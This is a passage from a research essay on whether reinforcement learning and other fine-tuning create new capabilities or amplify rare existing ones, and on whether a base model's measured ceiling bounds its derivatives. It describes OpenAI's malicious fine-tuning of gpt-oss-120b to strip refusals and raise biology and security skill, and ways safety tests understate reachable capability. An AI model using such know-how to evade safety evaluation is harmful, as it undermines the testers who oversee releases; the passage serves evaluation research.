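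The effect of model size is hard to judge from the published counts. The models with 14 billion weights lost far fewer problems than those with 1.5 billion, but they were also trained differently and tested on fewer problems, and many of the benchmarks had few unsolved problems left. Extrapolating from 14 or 32 billion weights to a much larger model with a much longer training run would be a guess.

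A developer with both sets of weights could test this directly by sampling the base model thousands of times on new problems that the RLVR model solves with sound reasoning. Outsiders can't run this test on a model whose base version they can't access.

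## When does fine-tuning create a capability?

To show that fine-tuning has created a capability, researchers need a kind of problem that the starting model practically never solves within a stated budget but the fine-tuned model solves within the same budget or a smaller one. A wrong first answer doesn't show that the starting model lacks the capability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, and got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 sampled attempts per problem, the starting model solved all 29, and about one attempt in four succeeded.

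A long run of failures only puts an upper limit on the model's success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that a tester can't reasonably rule out, 1 − 0.05^(1/K). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calculates this rate for 256 attempts. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of attempts and adds the chance that a group of 16 training attempts would contain a success at that rate.

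| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 16 training attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 53% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| 8,192 | 0.04% | 0.6% |

A problem that the starting model has failed 128 times in a row may therefore still give RLVR a correct answer to reinforce in nearly a third of its groups. Testing many problems of the same kind gives a more precise estimate. If the model fails all 128 attempts on each of 100 problems, its average success rate is probably below 0.03%, though a few of the problems could be much easier than the average.

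### Prolonged reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training might take RLVR beyond the base model. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning on varied tasks does this. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the evidence comes from a set of two-dimensional letter puzzles on which the starting model did poorly.

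Wu and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 attempts per problem and found that ProRL lost far more problems than it gained, so all 48 gains could be due to luck. The puzzle types on which ProRL kept its lead even with many attempts are better evidence of a new capability, because chance gains would not be concentrated in one type of puzzle.

The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so during ProRL training it may have assembled its new solutions from pieces of R1's. Sun and colleagues raise the related difficulty that when the training data is large and varied, it is hard to tell what the model learned or which problems it learned from.

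### Learning after a long plateau

Sun and colleagues therefore built families of programming problems, each of which calls for one strategy. The main families come from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language, with instructions that remove tape from the front and others that add tape to the end. They invented the syntax and the puzzles, so neither could have been in a model's pre-training data. In the family they studied most closely, a program has to accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours and reject all others.

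The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which its developers had already fine-tuned. It solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RLVR did not improve the model, because every attempt failed and received the same reward. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Progress stopped after about 100 training steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing all its tests.

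Training with partial credit had nevertheless prepared the model for the next stage, in which the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model solved every problem in the test set.

The abrupt rise doesn't show whether the model found something new, because what Li and Liu call tail reweighting can produce a similar curve. Suppose the model initially writes a correct program once in 100,000 attempts, and every 50 steps of training double the odds of a correct program. The success rate is only 0.5% after 450 steps, but it reaches 84% after 950.

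The model also made far more attempts during the plateau than the starting model was given. Each of the 450 steps used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 346,000 attempts, or some 470 for each of the 742 training problems. A fair test would give the starting model the same number of attempts. It might then produce a correct program or two, though its zero successes in 12,800 test attempts suggest that correct programs would be very rare. If the test is whether a model can solve a problem within the stated budget of 128 attempts, the training did create a capability.

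Success also depended on what the model had practised beforehand. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Two versions of the model started with the same basic puzzles. One then practised recognising patterns of colours, while the other practised reading colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two sets of practice puzzles were about equally difficult, but only the pattern puzzles led to near-complete success on the target family, which is also about recognising patterns.

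With partial credit on a harder family of problems, the share of test cases passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a complete solution.

### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has used only separately. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by reordering it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions and had it work through examples. They then fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

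In the second stage, the model practised problems that apply one function to the result of another, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The reward depended only on the final string. The tests used functions that had not appeared in this stage. The table compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same two-function problems.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
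|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct two-function solutions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%. The model in the first row got about 90% of single functions right, so it would have solved about 73% of three-function problems (0.9³) if it could have chained the functions without further errors. It solved almost none, so most of its failures came from combining the functions.

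The improvement also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the necessary arithmetic but had practised combining operations only on strings solved 35% of three-number puzzles.

Yuan and colleagues think that mixed benchmarks can hide this kind of learning. On problems the starting model already handles well, it catches up with the trained model after enough attempts. If most problems in a benchmark are like that, the average makes it look as if training only reranked existing answers. A blog post also titled *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) reports that, with many attempts, the gap between the models closes on problems with one function, closes less fully on those with two, and remains on those with three or more.

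Part of the gain could still come from reweighting. Before the second stage, the model solved about 5% of three-function problems, so training could reinforce some complete solutions that it already produced.

Combining functions may not have been new to the model either. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that a large pre-trained model may already have patterns of composition that further training only amplifies. Llama was trained on a great deal of code, where nested function calls are common. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to apply its existing habit of working from the innermost function outwards to functions with unfamiliar names. The transfer to Countdown fits this explanation at least as well as Yuan and colleagues' own, because pre-training might have produced such a general habit.

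*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used 24 of the same functions and again found that reinforcement learning after supervised training improved accuracy across different depths of nesting. By contrast, in *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately produced strong scores on each, often above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training on data where combining skills was never rewarded, and their own single-function result supports this explanation.

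But practice on combinations isn't always necessary. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Each training problem had one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. On some unseen pairs of complications, the share of correct programs rose from almost zero to 60–70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can merge two pieces of simulation without any new idea. The trained model still solved almost no problems that involved a different kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever.

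### A model whose training history is known

Nobody can search all of Llama's or Qwen's training data for earlier examples of a skill. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar of 20 symbols. A rule might expand b into dff, and the reverse step contracts dff back into b. They pre-trained the model on random chains of these steps, each applying one rule.

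In the reinforcement learning task, the model must contract a long string to the single symbol it came from. The reward depends on the format of the steps and the final symbol, but not on whether each step obeys the grammar. Answers are limited to 256 tokens, which is just enough for the ordinary solution at difficulty 1. Each further level adds a step that doesn't fit, so the model must find a shortcut. For instance, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model could go straight from bae to a. The pre-training data contained no such steps.

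The researchers sampled the pre-trained model up to 1,024 times on each of 80 problems, 16 at each level.

| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

On the two hardest levels, the pre-trained model failed all of its nearly 33,000 attempts. After reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3, the model solved problems from those two levels within 16 attempts.

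The researchers could see how this happened because a program can check every step against the grammar. The model first got better at ordinary contractions. Valid shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered ordinary steps by about 12,500. Later the model also learned to contract two separate parts of a string at once. Most of the shortcuts it used by the end had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was drawing on a stable set of methods rather than finding shortcuts by chance.

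Fine-tuning on the model's own successes improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off. It produced many shortcuts, most of them invalid. The results differ because GRPO also learns from failed attempts. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed, and a certain invalid step occurs in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. GRPO makes the step less likely because it is more common among the failures (75%) than among the successes (50%). Fine-tuning on successes trains the model to copy the step from the two successes that contain it.

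Pre-training still determined whether the shortcuts appeared. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often one contraction followed another in the data. In one comparison, two models were trained on about the same number of contractions, but one model's data had fewer of them in succession. Shortcuts emerged much less readily in that model, because its data covered every rule but contained too few examples of reductions carried out in series.

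This is the clearest case of creation, because the researchers know that the data contained no examples of a shortcut. The 256-token limit weakens the evidence, though. Above level 1, the ordinary method doesn't fit within it, so the pre-trained model might have solved some of these problems with a higher limit. If so, training created a shorter method for something the model could already do at greater length. But the limit can't fully explain the pre-trained model's failures, because it also failed more than a third of the level 1 problems, where the ordinary solution fits.

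The researchers repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. They gave the logic gates meaningless names and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. The resulting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that this method could finish within the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. It also used a shortcut that neither stage of training had required, correctly simplifying "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X in 7 of 9 circuits. However, Qwen3-4B's pre-training data very probably included Boolean algebra, and renaming the gates doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

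Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the whole training history in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. According to Qu's (2026) summary in *Primitives and Paths*, the gains from reinforcement learning depended strongly on whether the tasks were near the edge of what the model could already do. Using part of a fixed amount of compute for mid-training also substantially improved how well the later reinforcement learning generalised. The first result is also consistent with the sceptics' view, because a task near the edge may be one the model already solves occasionally. If so, drawing more samples from the model before reinforcement learning would reveal that the apparent creation was tail reweighting.

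### When the parts are not enough

Even if new capabilities come from combining old ones, a model that has all the parts may not be ready for reinforcement learning, as Qu's experiment shows. The task has two operations on a five-digit string. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then turns 23451 into 53451. Each test problem is a sequence of two to four operations and includes both F and G.

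Qu trained three small models on F and G separately until they performed each almost perfectly. Qu then trained some versions on 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. Every version then got 150 updates of reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of 150 new problems that each version solved.

| Model | Mixed examples | Before: one attempt | Before: 64 attempts | After: one attempt | After: 64 attempts |
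|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 99.1 |

Without mixed examples, reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models, because they had both skills but never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A hundred mixed examples were enough for them to start producing such solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of problems they solved, both in a single attempt and within 64 attempts.

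Gemma learned without any mixed examples, although it had failed all 9,600 of its attempts at the test problems. Qu found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start from. Training created the capability if we judge by 64 attempts on the test problems, but amplified an extremely rare one if we also count the training problems.

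Testing the parts separately can also mislead. Some models were trained on G only within 300 mixed sequences. They almost always failed when asked for G alone, yet they solved a few complete problems. Reinforcement learning then raised their single-attempt scores from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the parts helps predict the result once the success rate on complete solutions is known.

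*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found the same obstacle with chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy even after 80 million tokens. Supervised training on combinations reached about 40% on one set of functions and 48% on another, and reinforcement learning then raised these to about 50% and 61%. Together, the two stages used half as many tokens as direct reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the supervised examples, and reinforcement learning added only the last 10 to 13 points.

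### Solutions from outside the model

Cai and colleagues apply the same idea to competition mathematics. Because GRPO gets no signal from a problem when every attempt fails, the problems that most need a new method are the ones from which ordinary RLVR learns nothing. Their curriculum adds a few solutions by a teacher model and repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts each training problem 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
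2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems, some that the model solves only rarely and some that it has just failed to solve. The researchers fine-tune the model on these solutions.
3. Ordinary GRPO follows, on a range of problems that is hard but still includes enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

After three rounds, the curriculum models solved an average of 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 attempts than the starting models, across five models and three benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR lowered the share solved by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a starting model failed a test problem on all 256 attempts, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. The same counts imply that the curriculum models failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved, a far better balance of gains to losses than in Wu and colleagues' figures for ordinary RLVR.

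These numbers should be treated with caution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper reports 86 unsolved problems, but its pass@256 scores imply only 53. Some starting scores also look far too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge competition solutions, solved only 15% of MATH500 problems at the first attempt and none from AIME 2024. A short limit on answer length or an unsuitable prompt could have caused this. If the limit was too short, part of the gain may come from the model learning to finish in time. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37%, slightly more than the curriculum did, which is also consistent with a starting score that was too low.

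A larger sampling budget might also account for some of the 226. A model that fails a problem 256 times could still plausibly have a 1% success rate, and at that rate it would almost always solve the problem within 1,024 attempts. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the teacher. Ordinary RLVR received no outside solutions, so the result doesn't show that choosing the right problems would have been enough.

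A single demonstration can show a model a solution that it would sample only once in a billion tries, so the model doesn't have to find it by sampling. Li and Liu point out that the demonstration can come from a person, a stronger model, a search program or a tool. This is how distillation can do more than reweight existing capabilities, as Yue and colleagues' comparison of a distilled model with its base suggested.

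Long further training on new text works the same way, except that the examples are documents rather than answers. It is suited to adding facts, because a model can't learn about events after its training data ended by practising what it already knows. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 such news events, and it could then use those facts in new two-step questions. This arguably adds knowledge without changing the model's ability to reason with it, but on many tasks the model fails because it lacks the knowledge.

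### How much does it cost to add what pre-training left out?

Leaving material out of the pre-training data is the surest way to know that a model has not learned it. Researchers can then compare two models that fail equally badly on it, one that never saw the material and one that learned it and then had it suppressed. The difference in how much training they need to succeed measures how much harder it is to create a capability than to recover one.

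In Jain and colleagues' experiments with story models, a model that had unlearned plot twists reached a given level of skill at them in 300 training steps. A model that had never seen plot twists needed between one and ten times as many steps to reach the same level. This was a narrow skill, and the model could already write stories. A large body of missing knowledge should take more training, because the training has to supply all of it, whereas a few examples may be enough to undo a suppression.

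### Which conditions matter most?

Every successful case of reinforcement learning here had a usable learning signal, though it could be weak, as with Gemma, for which only 6 of 2,000 problems were solvable. When there was no signal, the researchers had to supply one through partial credit, easier related problems or worked solutions. Partial credit requires a program that can grade parts of the task, which is easy for code and harder for a mathematical argument.

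Prerequisite skills matter too, but having each skill separately was not clearly sufficient, and in Qu's tests of isolated skills it was not clearly necessary either. How the skills occurred together in earlier training seems at least as important. Qu cites similar evidence from Gandhi and colleagues (2025), who found that models without habits such as checking and backtracking improved less under reinforcement learning. Further pre-training on text rich in those habits substantially increased the later gains. When a skill is missing altogether, reinforcement learning has little to reinforce. Qu's models that had learned only F stayed at zero, even when they then received 100 mixed examples. Reinforcement learning could improve them only after they received 300 examples, which gave them more information from outside.

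When fine-tuning produces no new capability, too little computation is the explanation most easily overlooked. Sun and colleagues' model showed almost none of its eventual new behaviour after 400 steps of the final training stage, and neither did Abdulsalam and colleagues' after 4,000 iterations. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps. Steps aren't comparable across such different experiments, and more of them would not help where the model fails every attempt, but a short run that creates nothing is weak evidence that a long one would also create nothing.

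## Is a base model's measured ceiling a ceiling for its derivatives?

A tester who measures a base model before its release would like the results to cover the versions that other people later make from it. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fine-tuning within a budget B only reweights what the base model can already produce.
2. The tester has measured everything that reweighting can reach.
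3. So no derivative made within B does better than the tester measured.

The budget has to cover computing time, training examples and any help from stronger models.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is only as reliable as its premises. Most research on elicitation and creation concerns the reweighting premise, (1). But even if (1) is true, the argument fails if the measurement premise, (2), is false. In the worked example with β = 0.1, reweighting alone raised a success rate of one in 1,000 to 96%. A tester who tried each problem once on the base model would have recorded a score near zero, and a derivative with no new capability would have beaten that score by more than 90 percentage points.

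Establishing the measurement premise takes a lot of testing. Suppose a base model fails a dangerous task 100 times in a row. A true success rate of 3% is still plausible, and ideal reweighting at β = 0.1 would raise that to 99.9%. Ruling out a derivative that succeeds half the time would take about 66,000 failures in a row at the same β, and more with a weaker penalty.

The argument can also seem stronger than it is because "reweights" has a loose and a strict sense. In the loose sense, Li and Liu's algebra lets any fine-tuned model count as a reweighting of its base model, so the first premise is true by definition, but a tester would have to measure every possible answer. In the strict sense, reweighting stays within what the base model produces under a stated sampling budget. A tester can measure that, but the first premise is then an empirical claim, and it is false for some kinds of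 fine-tuning. The argument looks strongest when people read the first premise loosely and the second strictly.

### The argument under each meaning of "ceiling"

If the ceiling is the best score that any prompt has achieved, the argument usually fails because its measurement premise is false. A score from one attempt per problem barely reflects the rare successes that reweighting makes more frequent.

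The share of problems a base model solves at least once in many samples is a better candidate for a ceiling. This ceiling mostly held in the RLVR experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, where the trained models solved few problems that their starting models never did. But distilled models can exceed it by copying a stronger model's solutions, and some password-locked models can exceed it after a few demonstrations.

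The remaining option is for the tester to fine-tune the model a limited amount, as a developer would, and take the best score. This doesn't require the premise that fine-tuning only reweights existing capabilities, because the score also includes any new ones. It does assume that nobody else has a recipe that works much better with the same amount of fine-tuning.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* gives a formal version of such a ceiling. It calls a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if some program of at most b bits brings the model to the score δ. The ceiling for b bits is the highest δ that such a program can reach. Finding a program shows that a score is reachable but doesn't rule out higher ones, so any error in the estimated ceiling makes it too low. This is dangerous in a safety test because it understates what the model can be adapted to do.

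### The gap across thousands of models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how far derivatives rise above their base models in practice. It combines about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones. Most of the existing results come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025.

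For each test, Zhang and colleagues plotted the scores of fine-tuned models against the computation used to pre-train their base models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). They then fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models should fall below:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + bz))).

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the pre-training computation, and y₀, L, a and b are fitted. The fitting procedure places the curve near the top of the scores, instead of in the middle, by adding a penalty of 0.98 for each point by which a model scores above the curve and only 0.02 for each point by which it scores below. Moving the whole curve up or down stops reducing the total penalty when 0.98 times the share of models above equals 0.02 times the share below, which happens when 2% of the models are above.

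The table shows the height of the curve at 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly the compute needed to train a model with 11 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The last column shows how a curve fitted to models from one period compared with models from the next.

| Test | Subject | 98th percentile | Next period's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Some upward drift |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
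| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

"Stable" means that the share of newer models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is less strict than it sounds, because if the share fell to 96%, 4% of the newer models would be above the curve, twice as many as intended.

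Base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where fine-tuning brought the largest gains. This fits the evidence that a little fine-tuning can make a solution method or a format reliable, while new facts have to come from the training data. A base model's score is therefore a fair guide to its derivatives' scores on knowledge tests, but not in mathematics.

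Ranking base models by their own scores can also misjudge which will have the best derivatives. Base models with more pre-training quite often scored lower than those with less, but the best scores among derivatives rose much more consistently with pre-training. On MuSR, larger models were clearly better than smaller ones only after fine-tuning. The amount of pre-training may therefore be a better predictor of how well a new base model's derivatives will perform than the base model's own test results.

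### A percentile is not a maximum

By design, one model in fifty scores above the 98th-percentile curve, and an attacker needs only one such model. If each new derivative has a 2% chance of landing above the curve, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 will, and about 20 of 1,000 should.

Zhang and colleagues used a percentile rather than the highest score because the highest score in a group tends to rise with the number of models, even if methods don't improve, and a single odd result can determine it. One derivative of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next best scores among derivatives of the same base model were 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but suggest that such isolated results can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked answers.

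A percentile is the right measure for a company deciding how much computing power to buy, because it describes what a competent team can expect to achieve. It is too low for a safety tester, but the raw maximum may count memorised answers as capability. The tester would do better to test the few derivatives above the curve on new problems. If they keep their lead, they are the best available evidence of how far the base model can go.

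The curve also pools all base models with similar amounts of pre-training, so it is not a ceiling for any particular one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training recipe could raise the curve. Their method would detect this only after too many new models had landed above the old curve, and people would already be using those models by then.

### Newer derivatives of older base models

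The best way to check whether a ceiling lasts is to keep the base models fixed while fine-tuning methods improve. Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard. Many came from older families, including 143 derivatives of Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 124 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. For models released after the leaderboard closed, they plotted derivatives of familiar base models separately from derivatives of new ones.

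On most tests, the best new scores still fell below the curves fitted to the leaderboard. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the boundary rose, but hardly at all for base models with less pre-training. For tests of knowledge and general reasoning, this is evidence that the limits on derivatives can hold through a year or more of further work by many developers.

However, the written results combine old and new base models, so they don't show how much of the rise in mathematics came from better fine-tuning of old ones. The sample also consisted mostly of popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. These models may not reflect anyone's best effort to maximise a particular score, let alone a dangerous capability.

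Another estimate in the study suggests a much larger change but is harder to interpret. For models with 13 billion weights, the 98th percentile on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. This comparison holds model size fixed but not pre-training. Newer base models may have been trained on far more text, and more mathematics, than older ones, so we can't attribute the whole rise to fine-tuning.

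### From DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1-Zero

In at least one case, a derivative scored far above its base model's initial score. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by training DeepSeek-V3-Base with RLVR alone, using no demonstrations. During training, the model's average single-attempt score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so the initial score was not a ceiling.

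The run was large for fine-tuning but small next to pre-training. It took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, the model would have generated about 210 billion tokens, which is 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion in its pre-training data. (A token costs more in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate it before training on it, but the total was probably still a few per cent.)

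The KL penalty did little to keep R1-Zero close to its base model. Its coefficient β was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. The penalty therefore discouraged sudden changes but did not limit how far the model could move from the base over the whole run.

The result does not show that reinforcement learning created a new capability. The developers attribute it to the potential of the pre-trained model, whose data contained a great deal of mathematics and code. The data also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, though the developers say they did not add these on purpose. They think this data enabled the base model to generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

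The initial score of 15.6% is compatible with this and with other explanations. A model could reach that average by solving about five of the 30 problems every time and the rest never. It could also solve each problem about once in six attempts, in which case it would solve 93% of them within 16 attempts. In the second case, a tester who sampled the base model repeatedly would have expected a derivative like R1-Zero. So the gap shows that a single-attempt score is not a ceiling, but it leaves open whether heavy sampling would have given a valid one.

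One derivative's measured performance is not a ceiling for other derivatives either. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base model, using a longer sequence of demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The table compares the two derivatives.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
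| Aider-Polyglot (editing programs) | 12.2% | 53.3% |

R1-Zero and R1 scored almost the same in mathematics, which might suggest that both were near the limit of what this base model and these methods could achieve. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests program editing, R1 scored more than four times as high. A tester who had fine-tuned the base model only with R1-Zero's training method would have set the ceiling for program editing 41 points too low.

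### Earlier estimates of the same gap

Before the recent reasoning models, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed fine-tuning, prompting, tools and other improvements that developers make after pre-training, and compared them by calculating a compute-equivalent gain. If an improved model performs as well as an unimproved one trained with five times as much computation, the gain is 5.

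"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) estimates how much extra training compute would match the improvement from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Most of the techniques it reviews were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Those that required fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. For example, OpenAI trained a second network to pick the best of 100 solutions to school mathematics problems, which let a model with 6 billion weights beat one with 175 billion. This was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute and added about 0.05% to the training cost, although each answer then took about 200 times as much computation.

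The gains already varied by task in 2023, much as Zhang and colleagues later found. When Google fine-tuned its PaLM models on scientific papers with properly formatted equations, the gain was more than 67 on the MATH benchmark but about 5 on a test of science knowledge. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 according to human raters, but none on many standard language tests.

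These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results from researchers who had reason to choose tests that suited their methods. A large gain may also reflect only that further pre-training barely helps on that test. If ten times as much computation adds two points and a technique adds four, the technique counts as a 100-fold gain, even though four points may not matter much. The review is useful for its general finding that a small amount of later work can improve a model as much as several times the original training computation would, but its numbers describe models that are several generations old.

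### Fine-tuning a model for the worst case

If a base model's score isn't a ceiling for its derivatives, a developer can make the most dangerous derivatives itself and test them. OpenAI did this before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff, good reinforcement learning software, relevant training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of fine-tuning but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers simulated the attacker using OpenAI's own training methods and kept the resulting models private.

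The training started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, not a base model. One part removed the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which changes which requests it answers but not its underlying capability. The other part aimed to make it more capable in biology and computer security, using specialised data and tools such as a web browser.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it could use the browser better. On Wallace and colleagues' own tests, the model still scored below OpenAI's o3, a stronger model from the same year, on all but one measure. On tests run with the outside group SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. In computer security, the scores improved slightly, by less than the margin of error, and no model completed the most realistic exercises without hints.

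OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities has a level called High, which in biology means giving novices real help in creating known threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group at OpenAI reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The result contributed to the decision to release the weights.

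The gain in computer security was small even though the researchers tried several methods. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 264 security exercises, and separately by SFT on successful solutions from a predecessor of o3. They also had the model choose among several possible next actions. Neither SFT nor choosing among actions added more than four percentage points. Most of the remaining failures came from poor use of time and tools, and the released model had already had extensive training in such general skills.

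This suggests that more fine-tuning of one kind can add little if a model's developer has already done a lot of it. R1-Zero scored 62 points higher in mathematics than its base model, which had never had such training, while gpt-oss-120b gained almost nothing in security from a similar method. A measured ceiling is therefore more credible for a thoroughly trained release than for a base model. The comparison is loose, though, because the two teams trained different skills and DeepSeek's run may have been much larger.

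The same study shows how a ceiling based on repeated sampling can be too high. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the model's success rates that it would solve 75% of the professional-level exercises at least once in 367 attempts. None of their training brought its normal performance close to that. The model seems to have been capable of producing the solutions, but the training did not make it produce them reliably.

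They give several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, and their tools were simple. They also did not try further pre-training on the dangerous biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. They compared gpt-oss with a similar model whose data had not had the same reduction in biology, and found no clear difference in scores. That makes an easy gain from the missing material less likely, but it does not measure how much the material would add.

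### Gains that need no training

A ceiling on fine-tuning also leaves out everything people build around a model. Davidson and colleagues' examples include web browsers, calculators and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan a task, store notes and pass work to copies of itself. They could not calculate a compute-equivalent gain for some tasks, because no language model could do them without such software, however much pre-training it had.

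Even simple procedures can improve a model's results, but they don't always. Taking R1-Zero's most common answer from several attempts at each AIME problem raised its score from 77.9% to 86.7%. The fine-tuned gpt-oss model could browse the web during security exercises, but it didn't try to in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Taking the most common answer did not improve its biology scores either.

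Tools and fine-tuning can also reinforce each other, since fine-tuning can teach a model to use a particular tool. Testing the model and the tools separately would miss this effect. A tester has to fine-tune the model with the tools that an attacker would give it, and repeat the test when much better tools appear.

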